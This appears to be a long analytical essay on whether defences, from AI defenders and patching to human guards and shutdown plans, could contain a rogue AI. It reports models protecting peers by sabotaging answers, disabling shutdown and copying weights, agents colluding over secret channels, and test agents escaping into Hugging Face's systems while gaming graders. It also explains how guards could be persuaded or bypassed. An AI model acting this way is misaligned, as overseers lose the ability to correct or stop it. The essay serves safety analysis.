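The defenders might also notice an attack and choose not to stop it. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that every model the researchers evaluated, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes acted to protect another model, although nobody had given it that goal. The models put deliberate errors in their answers, disabled shutdown processes and copied model weights out of the system. In *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That*, Toback (2026) describes one scenario in which a fictional company told Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server, and obeying meant shutting down another AI.

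The researchers don't know why this happens. Fortune (2026) reports that the models may be imitating the way people protect one another, but the researchers also mention "something resembling AI solidarity". To shut down rogue AIs reliably, an AI defender would have to overcome this tendency.

Today's models are clumsy at colluding. In *Colosseum* (2026), researchers gave AI agents with a shared task a secret channel for talking to one another. Most of the models tended to collude without any prompting. But they often planned to collude and then didn't act on the plan, so an overseer who read only their messages would overestimate the danger. More capable models might follow their plans more consistently.

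Finnveden expects that several disloyal superintelligences would be able and willing to overthrow humanity together and divide what they gained. Davidson asks why they would side with each other and not with humans. A single AI could expose the rest in return for a reward. Humans could promise the reward through courts and contracts, whereas AIs plotting a coup would have little reason to trust one another. Finnveden favours offering such deals but doubts that humans would offer enough. If the AIs accused each other, people might also be unable to tell which one was telling the truth.

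### When AI defence could still work

The argument for AI defenders is strongest when several developers have AIs of similar ability and at least one of those AIs is loyal. The developers must also be independent of each other, because ten companies that train on the same data or depend on one supplier's AI might provide little more protection than one.

Defence is easier when the best AIs are close in capability and progress is slower. Buterin expects AI to take longer than *AI 2027* suggests and says that the argument becomes more convincing the longer it takes. He therefore supports slowing down superintelligence, preferably through a treaty on the most advanced hardware. Any slowdown would have to include military developers, because he regards them and others close to the armed forces as the main source of risk.

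A head start for defenders might matter even more than a small gap, because many defences take longer to install than to invent. Yudkowsky doubts that defenders will get one, and in the discussion of Buterin's essay he asked why nobody had already built an AI that could talk people out of psychosis brought on by chatbots. But Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos, which shows that a head start is possible, at least when the company with the best AI wants to provide one.

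Even a good balance might not last. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that an aligned AI may not stay aligned, particularly if it has to compete with powerful misaligned ones. For example, a defender that always asks for human approval will respond more slowly than an attacker that doesn't. Its owners will be tempted to remove that safeguard in an emergency, when they have the least time to check whether the AI is still aligned.

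## Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more: evidence from computer security

Computer security is the main test of whether defenders can keep up, because capable AI is already used against real defences there. Attackers and defenders each want to find flaws in software before the other does, and both can use AI. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) explain why equal help would probably still shift the balance between them.

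### Equal progress and lasting gaps

Garfinkel and Dafoe found that in simple models of land war and of hacking, when both sides invest more, the attacker gains at first, but beyond some point the defender does. A border wall can work in a similar way. A country that can afford to wall only half its border gains little, because invaders go around the wall. If both sides then double their spending, the country can close the gap, which helps it more than the extra soldiers help the invaders.

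In hacking, the attacker is looking for a zero day, a flaw that the attacker has found and the defenders haven't. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. The attacker finds each one with chance *p*, and the defender finds and fixes each one with chance *q*. If their discoveries are independent, the average number of flaws left for the attacker is

100 × *p* × (1 − *q*).

| Attacker finds | Defender finds and fixes | Flaws left for the attacker |
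|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1 |
| 50% | 50% | 25 |
| 99% | 99% | 1 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 10 |

In the first three rows, the attacker and defender are equally skilled. When neither can find many flaws, better tools mostly help the attacker find ones the defender has missed. Once both can find nearly all of them, the defender misses very few. Progress can therefore end up favouring the defender if the two stay equally skilled, but not if the attacker keeps a lead. In the last row, the defender is far better than in the second, but the attacker still has ten flaws to choose from.

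An average of one flaw isn't safe either, since one may be enough. If both sides are at 99%, there is still a 63% chance that the attacker has at least one. If both reach 99.9%, the chance falls to about 10%. But some attacks need several flaws at once. Stuxnet, for example, used four zero days in Windows.

The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, which is probably too pessimistic. If attackers and defenders use similar AI models, they will tend to find the same flaws, and a flaw that both have found is no use to the attacker. If each side finds 50% of the flaws, a correlation of 0.4 between their discoveries would cut the number left for the attacker from 25 to 15. The defender therefore benefits from using an AI model similar to the attacker's, although similar mistakes are a weakness when AI models check one another.

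The model also assumes, too optimistically, that the number of flaws is fixed. In practice, programmers add new code all the time, and AI helps them write much more of it. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that the long run would clearly favour defence only if defenders could find the large majority of their flaws faster than new ones appeared.

Another assumption of the model, that a flaw is harmless once a defender has found it, turned out to be the most important one in 2026.

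### What AI could break into by December 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, an attack on a small, weakly defended network. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the first version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6 of 10. The later version also successfully attacked a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done.

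AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). It followed many of the practices that security experts recommend, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no weak path deliberately left for models to find.

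On 1 December the institute published its results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin gives these figures for three OpenAI models:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

No human helped the models. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." In about seven months, AI went from sometimes beating a weakly defended network to always beating a much better defended one.

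The test conditions made the task easier in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public versions would probably do worse. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

Switching off the safeguards is a reasonable way to test what a rogue AI or a thief with stolen weights could do, since a trained refusal to hack wouldn't stop either of them. The lack of a security team in the test is a much bigger limitation. A company that notices an intruder can disconnect machines, change passwords and call for help, so an AI that is easy to detect might not get far.

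An outside evaluation suggests that GPT-6 Astra is better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol at breaking into computer systems, but not noticeably better at staying hidden. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested different skills in separate exercises. Astra scored 100% at simulated network attacks, up from Sol's 94%, and 100% at finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%. But it scored only 52% at evasion, almost the same as Sol's 51%.

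Irregular judged that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. AISI, by contrast, said its results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical". OpenAI uses that rating for a model that can either develop working attacks on many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. Both evaluators may be right, because they used different targets and "hardened" has no exact meaning.

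Many real networks are easier to attack than Zero Energy. In the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that most of the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.

Criminals were slower to use AI than the tests might suggest. In September, Martin wrote that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks comparable to the rise in repairs. Martin (2026) then reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that by 24 November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency said that none of the weaknesses involved were new. Cheap, openly available models had made familiar attacks faster, more persistent and less expensive.

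### Twice as many known flaws

Defenders have also been finding software flaws. The usual measure is the number of CVEs, which are entries in a public catalogue of these flaws. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for the year by 13 November. Another count was 97,664. Both are about twice the 48,150 recorded in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching code with AI.

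Microsoft is the clearest example. A year ago it fixed about 100 flaws a month. In October 2026 it fixed more than 1,400, more than in all of 2020, its previous record year (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). Attackers had used only one of them before the fix. In November Microsoft fixed another 1,093, and again attackers had used only one beforehand (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*).

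These are successes for defence, because a flaw that Microsoft repairs before anyone attacks it raises *q* in the model. The number of published flaws is a bad measure of how unsafe software has become, because most of these flaws already existed and nobody had looked hard enough to find them.

VulnCheck also found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%. If that share stays the same while the total number of flaws doubles, the number exploited still doubles, from roughly 670 to 1,400 on these figures.

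Cisco Talos, a security group that uses a different list, found a smaller increase. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that published flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to the American government's list of exploited flaws rose 37%. On that measure, attackers are exploiting more flaws than before but not keeping pace with discoveries. Neither list includes attacks that nobody has noticed, and attackers may yet exploit flaws published this autumn.

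Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through the old code. This is the later stage of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, in which defenders are running out of flaws to find. A leveling off is plausible for a program that rarely changes, but a company that uses AI to double its output of new code may keep adding new flaws for its security team to find.

### Why repair is the bottleneck

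Finding a flaw protects people only once someone fixes it, and fixes can lag far behind discoveries. This has happened with Anthropic's Project Glasswing, the programme that gave selected defenders early access to Mythos. Anthropic reports some of the flaws its models find to open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain, and it keeps a public ledger of the results. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a VulnCheck review of the ledger counted 217 flaws marked as fixed, against 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. On those figures, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them.

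The gap between findings and fixes was growing. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but recorded only 15 more fixes. Not every finding is a real flaw. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

The ledger makes defence look worse than it is, though, because it leaves out the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products (Cornelißen, *Glasswing*, 2026). Outside reviewers had confirmed 94.2% of the findings they checked, although they had checked only about a sixth of the total (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid*, 2026). By the end of November, confirmed repairs had risen to 629 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic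 Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026). This total may not count quite the same thing as the earlier one, but even 629 is only about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic had identified in open-source projects.

Repairing a flaw is slow because it takes several steps, and AI has sped up some of them much more than others. A maintainer has to confirm that the flaw is real, write a change that removes it, and check that the change doesn't break anything else. Every organisation that uses the program then has to install the new version. An AI model can write the change in minutes, but installation can still be slow. A bank may have to test the new version against its own software first, and a factory may be unable to restart a control system until its next planned shutdown.

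Attackers don't have most of these worries. If a hospital's AI agent accidentally crashed its computers while installing a fix, patients could be hurt, but an attacker whose agent accidentally caused the same crash might not care. Dave Chismon, an NCSC official, warned in September that defenders couldn't yet use AI as freely as attackers could, so AI-assisted attacks would probably grow while automated defences struggled to keep up.

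The formula can include this delay. Let *r* be the share of discovered flaws that someone repairs on the target's machines before an attack. The number left for the attacker becomes 100 × *p* × (1 − *qr*), where *q* is now only the defender's chance of finding a flaw. The table compares two equally skilled sides before and after AI makes both much better at finding flaws.

| Share of discovered flaws repaired in time | Flaws left when both sides find 50% | Flaws left when both sides find 99% |
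|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25 | 1 |
| 90% | 28 | 11 |
| 50% | 38 | 50 |
| 10% | 48 | 89 |

If defenders repair every flaw they find, better AI on both sides removes nearly all the attacker's opportunities. If they repair only half, the same progress leaves them worse off than before. In this example, they break even when they repair about two thirds. When they repair less than half, any equal improvement in finding flaws helps the attacker. So the same AI models can make Microsoft's software safer while making a neglected program, or a company that never updates its computers, more dangerous to rely on.

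Anthropic has responded partly by giving maintainers less time to repair flaws. By custom, someone who finds a flaw tells the maintainer privately and publishes the details only after a deadline. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens that deadline from 90 days to 30 for the more serious flaws and 45 for the rest. Secrecy protects users less if an attacker's AI is likely to find the same flaw anyway, and a shorter deadline may persuade companies to make repairs sooner. But it doesn't give overworked volunteers more time to work on repairs, and if a maintainer misses the deadline, the flaw will be published before it is repaired.

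### Organisations that patch slowly

Most computers are not protected by a security team like Microsoft's. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) distinguish "leading-edge" organisations, which invest heavily in security and can change quickly, from "trailing-edge" ones, which rely on old software, have too few security staff and install security fixes late. They argue that most discussion of the offence-defence balance applies only to leading-edge organisations.

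In a British government survey, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and even that seems slow compared with an attack that takes 15 hours. Only 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and 19% had given any staff security training in the past year.

Such neglect may have been a sensible gamble. Murphy and Stone argue that the number of attacks has depended more on the number of skilled criminals than on the number of vulnerable companies. Suppose breaking into a small company would earn a criminal $5,000 on average but take $10,000 worth of expert labour. Nobody would bother, however bad the company's security was. If AI cuts the cost to a few hundred dollars, every company like it becomes worth attacking, even though its security hasn't changed. Arrest may also become less of a deterrent,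 since investigators often identify hackers by their personal habits, which may not show when AI does the hacking.

Murphy and Stone expected these organisations to invest more only after attackers had done them substantial damage, because companies usually raise security spending after a successful attack. These organisations do tend to protect themselves only after being harmed, although this isn't true of people in general.

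The NCSC's findings in November fit this account, written more than a year earlier. Attackers were going after old weaknesses more quickly and cheaply, and the agency said that organisations that failed to do the basics had less room for error. In the same month, its chief executive, Richard Horne, blamed the coming danger on flaws that people had "tolerated for far too long" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

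Slow organisations get some help. A small firm that keeps its email and files with Google gets much of Google's security without doing anything, and many phones and laptops update themselves. Murphy and Stone accept this, but point out that such customers often also have software and equipment that nobody else will look after.

It is therefore hard to say which side AI favours overall. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that the question is probably not very useful, because people should try to shift the balance towards defence whatever it is now. That is fair advice for a government deciding what to fund, but anyone who hopes that hardened software could hold off a rogue AI still needs to know whether it would be strong enough. For them, the average level of security matters less than the security of the weakest systems that a society can't do without.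 A rogue AI looking for computers to copy itself onto could avoid well-defended companies like Google and start with companies that haven't updated their software in months.

### From today's models to a superintelligence

The model is encouraging in one respect for defence against a superintelligence, because no attacker can find more than 100% of the flaws. If defenders have repaired 99 of the 100, even a perfect attacker has only one left, so the result depends almost entirely on how thorough the defenders were. They don't have to be as intelligent as the attacker, but they do have to find and repair nearly every flaw first, perhaps with AI models that they can trust for this narrow job.

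But this works only if the defenders can recognise every kind of flaw. Suppose the program has another 20 flaws that no human or present AI would recognise. The defenders would have no chance of fixing those, so a superintelligence that could see them could exploit all 20. Rowhammer, a memory attack that can undermine even formally verified software, was this kind of flaw for people who had thought only about mistakes in code. The 2026 figures provide little evidence about such flaws, because both sides have mostly been finding familiar kinds faster.

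The attackers in these tests are also not superhuman in every respect. The Astra models can break into a well-built network more cheaply than a team of experts could, but GPT-6 Astra's evasion score was little more than half. A superintelligence would presumably be much better at hiding, which would most weaken defences that rely on noticing an intruder. The tests can't show by how much, because Zero Energy had nobody on duty to notice an intrusion. A more informative test would put a model against a good security team with its own AI tools, and repeat the contest as both sides' models improved. If the defenders kept winning, that would be some evidence that the later stage of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model can happen in practice.

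Even without such a test, the pace of AI progress is a warning. AISI's hardest range took five months to build, and the first Astra model that tried it beat it. New models will probably soon beat any barrier designed to withstand the best current AI with only a little to spare.

Success in computer security might not carry over to other kinds of defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence follows the same pattern, although defence against swarms of drones might. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives a biological example, in which even defenders with a very capable AI for predicting proteins might not easily find a cure for a poison that attackers had designed with a somewhat weaker model.

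Software is unusually easy to defend in one respect, because a repair is only information. Microsoft can write one and send copies to a billion computers at almost no cost, and any computer that installs it gets the full benefit. Vaccines reach people far more slowly, and nobody can fix a weakness in the human immune system by sending out an update.

Power grids are somewhere in between. Their operators can patch the control software, though they often do it slowly, but the software controls machines that can break, as the Iranian centrifuges did. If an attacker wrecks a power station's generator, engineers might fix the software flaw the same afternoon and then wait many months for a new generator. The NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years (*Cyber chief*, 2026).

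## Whether human gatekeepers can be persuaded

Some of a power grid's staff must be able to change its settings and install new programs, however well engineers repair its software. An attacker who can persuade one of these employees doesn't need a software flaw. Confining an AI has the same weakness, because somebody has to read what the AI writes and decide what to do about it.

### The AI-box experiments

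In 2002 Yudkowsky was arguing with people who thought a superhuman AI would be safe if it could only exchange text with its programmers. They said they could always refuse to release it. Yudkowsky offered to play the AI in a private online chat lasting at least two hours, with a doubter as the gatekeeper. The gatekeeper could resist in any way, including simply refusing to be convinced, but had to keep talking. The AI won only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily let it out. Otherwise, Yudkowsky would pay the gatekeeper $10 in the first game and $20 in the second.

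Both gatekeepers let the AI out. Yudkowsky later played three more games for higher stakes, winning one and losing two.

Nobody outside the games knows how the AI won, because the rules forbid both players from revealing anything except the outcome. Yudkowsky reasoned that if people knew which argument had worked, they would say it wouldn't have worked on them. But the secrecy makes the result hard to believe. In *Shut up and do the impossible*, Yudkowsky quotes one reader who suspected that the games were faked, and another who said they could have typed "No" every few minutes while reading other web pages.

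Other people have since played, with mixed results. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!*, Tuxedage reported winning one game as the gatekeeper and another as the AI. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* reports a win for the AI player.

This evidence is weak. Three wins in Yudkowsky's five games are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, and that range assumes the games were a fair sample. They weren't, because Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against people who recommended boxing an AI and couldn't imagine being persuaded. Players of other games may also be more likely to write about a surprising result. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

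If the players reported honestly, the games show that a person who has firmly decided to refuse can still be persuaded. They are much weaker evidence of how real guards would behave. The AI player was only human and couldn't offer real bribes or make real threats, so a superintelligence might do better. But the gatekeepers risked only money, knew that nobody would get hurt, and weren't allowed to consult a friend or a committee, so real guards might be harder to persuade.

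### Persuasion in controlled experiments

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues measured AI persuasion much more carefully than earlier studies had. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports their four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or AI persuader, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which kind of persuader they had. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

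The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most returned for a second attempt after practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place. The table shows how far each group moved opinions, compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics.

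| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinions | Further points by which AI beat them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage came largely from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. People containing an AI could therefore make it less persuasive by limiting the length and speed of its messages, although it might still argue as well as a champion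 debater.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more than a control group, and those who talked to the AI gave 21p more than the control group.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied persuasion hidden in ordinary chatbot use. The study gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, some participants' chatbots argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. These arguments moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero on that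 question. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

Hidden persuasion failed partly because the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was meant to persuade never saw a mention. But those who saw more mentions were no more persuaded, so a passing remark may be much weaker than a sustained argument. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. The open conversation worked far better, but the attempt to persuade was also far more obvious.

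That is partly reassuring for someone guarding an AI, because the most effective kind of persuasion is also the easiest to notice and report. It also suggests that guards shouldn't have long conversations with the AI.

### From changing an opinion to breaking a rule

People risk nothing by agreeing more strongly with a policy, and a donor in the experiment could lose at most £1. A guard who releases an AI breaks a rule, may lose their job, and knows in advance that the AI might try to persuade them. We cannot convert a 13-point change of opinion into the chance that a guard gives in.

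Two smaller studies come closer, because they measured whether people did what an AI wanted. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) investigated romance scams. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with two partners they thought were human, one of whom was an AI. On the last day each partner asked them to install a harmless app, and 46% did so for the AI, compared with 18% for the human. Those percentages represent only about ten people and four people, and the two partners recommended different apps. Still, the AI won more trust in a week than a trained human did, and a guard may work with an AI for years.

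In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), 120 people used an AI adviser that sometimes had a hidden goal. In one task, a coding assistant meant to help build a website tried to get access to the user's whole home folder. Advisers with hidden goals got people to make the decision that served the goal 65.4% of the time. When a second AI watched the conversation and privately warned the user, this fell to 30.4%, even though the second AI was a weaker model. The warnings also made people somewhat less likely to follow good advice.

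The participants had no rule against giving the AI what it wanted, so real guards would probably resist more often. But the AI wasn't superhuman, and it had only about ten turns of conversation to succeed.

### Requiring several people to agree

Vermeer and Heitzenrater describe people as "side channels", routes by which an AI could get round a security protocol without breaking it. Because persuasion can fail or expose the AI, they recommend requiring several people to approve an action (multi-party authorisation) and dividing secrets among several people.

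Suppose five people must all agree before an AI gets internet access, and the AI has a 30% chance of persuading each one. If they decide independently, the chance that it persuades all five is 0.3^5, or about 0.24%. The 30% figure is only illustrative, but it is roughly the success rate in Wachowiak and colleagues' study when people had a warning.

Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the AI finds one appeal that persuades all five guards at once, such as a convincing story that a pandemic has begun and only the AI can stop it. The total chance is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0024, or about 10%. Adding five more guards would hardly change the total, because the same appeal would persuade them too.

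Repeated attempts are just as dangerous. If the AI can make a thousand independent attempts, each with a 0.24% chance, it succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − 0.0024)^1000, or about 91%. The result is very different if a failed attempt can lead somebody to raise the alarm and shut the AI down:

| Situation | Chance that all five give in |
|---|---|
| One attempt, independent guards | 0.24% |
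| One attempt, with a 10% chance of a shared appeal | 10% |
| A thousand attempts, and nobody reports a failure | 91% |
| The same, but each failure has a 1% chance of ending the attempts | 20% |
| The same, but each failure has a 50% chance of ending them | 0.5% |

Keeping the guards independent, limiting the AI's attempts, and attaching consequences to failed attempts matter more than the number of guards. Guards who refuse the AI but don't report the attempt give only modest protection.

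The figure of a thousand attempts also holds only if the AI has to persuade all five guards afresh each time. If a guard who has given in stays persuaded, the AI can work on them one by one. With ten tries at each guard, it would have about an 87% chance of persuading all five, using at most 50 conversations. Persuasion does wear off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But the AI could finish in days, so approvals should expire unless all five guards give theirs within the same few minutes.

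### Two-person rules in practice

People who guard nuclear weapons and money have used two-person rules for decades. In an American missile launch centre, two officers must turn their keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. A second launch centre must normally agree too. The Air Force also forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon, and each member of a pair must understand the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong.

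In banks, one employee typically enters a large payment and another approves it. Many banks also make staff in sensitive jobs take two consecutive weeks off each year. Somebody else then does their work and may discover a fraud that needs constant attention to stay hidden. A laboratory could similarly rotate the people who guard an AI, so that the AI has less time to win any one person's trust.

These rules fail when the second person relies on someone else to have done the check. In August 2007 American airmen mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed missiles onto a bomber, which flew them from North Dakota to Louisiana. Several crews in a row had skipped the checks that would have revealed the warheads, and nobody noticed the warheads were missing for about a day and a half.

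AI can also imitate a guard's colleagues. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million to criminals after a video call with AI-generated fakes of several colleagues. Guards therefore need to meet in person, or confirm each other's approval by a method the AI can't imitate, such as a cryptographic key on a separate device.

Such rules are too slow for everyday decisions. They suit missile launches because launch orders are extremely rare, but if every office email needed five signatures, people would soon sign without reading. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* doubts that people could put layers of human guards around everything an AI might turn into a weapon, from water supplies to self-driving cars.

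### An AI that people already trust

A more basic objection is that an AI might never have to ask a guard to release it, because it already needs access to files, software and sometimes money to do useful work. The coding assistant in Wachowiak and colleagues' study made an ordinary request for folder access as part of setting up a website. If a supervisor read only one in ten such requests, a single harmful one would have a 90% chance of getting through unread.

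Under Yudkowsky's rules for the box experiments, the AI doesn't win by getting the gatekeeper to accept a blueprint for a dangerous machine, even if a real AI could obviously use the machine to escape. In the discussion of *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, the AI player describes designing tiny robots that the gatekeeper's engineers approved and released into the atmosphere. The player thought this would amount to escaping in real life, but it didn't count in the game. Vinge's prisoner, who gets free by giving helpful advice, would have lost the game too.

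Requiring approval from several guards can still protect the few actions that matter most, such as copying a model's weights out of the building, but only if nobody can reach the same result through a series of smaller permissions that each need one signature. The guards also have to know what they are approving. If the AI wrote the software that displays the requests, it could show every guard a harmless request and carry out a different one, without having to persuade any of them. The guards would need to read requests on computers whose software the AI had no part in writing, which becomes harder to arrange as a laboratory hands more of its programming to AI.

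## Whether anything can be done once a hostile AI is loose

Anyone who plans to build defences only after an AI has caused harm is counting on being able to stop it then. Gruetzemacher divides cases where an AI has escaped control into those where regaining control would be extremely costly and those where it would be impossible. People can plan a response to the first kind, but they can deal with the second only by preparing beforehand, so that regaining control would be possible, though still very expensive.

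People first have to stop the AI from acting and spreading, by cutting off the computers, networks, electricity, factories or robots it depends on. They then have to remove it before they switch everything back on, or it will start again. Gruetzemacher warns that removing it may be much harder than stopping it, because an AI could leave dormant copies of itself on devices in many places. If it has hidden 1,000 copies and searchers have a 99% chance of finding each one, they will miss about ten on average. Even at 99.99%, there is roughly a 10% chance that they miss at least one. Missing one isn't always a disaster, because a surviving copy still needs a powerful enough computer to run on.

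### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI had to stop escaped agents in July 2026, when models in a hacking test broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were mostly trying to cheat on the test by finding the answers elsewhere.

There had been earlier signs. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents leaving each other messages in an internal software store and reaching the internet, which they weren't supposed to do. The leaders who handled a security incident involving the same store on 5 July didn't realise how important what the team had seen was. Their staff rebuilt the store, which happened to erase the messages. They then restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents were back on the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several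 warnings and failed to act on them.

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials already exposed on the internet. About 30 hours later, agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that autonomous AI agents had attacked it. According to a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack that day but did not realise until 20 July that its own agents were responsible.

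According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, a monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 on 19 July, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage, broke out of their enclosure onto the machine underneath, and created an administrator account.

The response worked because the agents were part of a test that OpenAI was running and could end. The agents had also made little effort to hide from people, although they did try to fool the software that graded them. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but OpenAI made this judgement already knowing what the attack looked like, and an AI that wanted to stay free would try to disguise what it was doing.

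### Pulling the plug

It's harder to stop an AI that runs on somebody else's computers. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, describe six steps that Americans could try in turn:

| Step | Who would take it | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor the AI | Its developer, or the company using it | The AI hides what it is doing |
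| Disconnect it and cancel its passwords | Developer or cloud company | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other companies' computers |
| Shut down the data centre | The data centre's operator | The operator refuses or doesn't answer |
| Make network companies cut it off | Network companies | They miss one connection |
| Cut the electricity | Power company, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the data centre running |

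Their main example is a medium-sized company that licenses a model, retrains it for hacking and runs it in rented data centre space. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and power companies, and demands payments. It sends the company false logs, so the company sees nothing wrong. The original developer can't shut it down, because the licence gave the developer no control over the retrained version.

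When a hostile AI is in one known building, cutting the power ought to stop it, but Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could do so both quickly and lawfully. If the companies involved refused to act, the government would probably have to go to court. Data centres also have backup power, which kept them running in two recent cases after they lost their grid connection. Officials might ignore the law if civilisation were at stake, but would be much less likely to do so for an AI that was only moderately dangerous.

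These obstacles are worse if the AI is trying to create them. It could persuade the operator to wait, or falsify the evidence so that officials couldn't agree there was an emergency. And if it could move to another data centre faster than anyone could notice and issue an order, cutting the power wouldn't stop it. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so it could go to many more places, which are smaller and harder to spot.

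### Last resorts against an AI that has spread

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three responses to the worst case, an AI that has spread around the world and threatens human survival or the American government. The United States might be able to carry out these responses quickly, worldwide and on its own.

The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground. Each explosion would send out an electromagnetic pulse, which creates sudden high voltages in wires and can ruin the electronics attached to them. At its strongest, the pulse reaches about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to put 500 volts across a wire one centimetre long.

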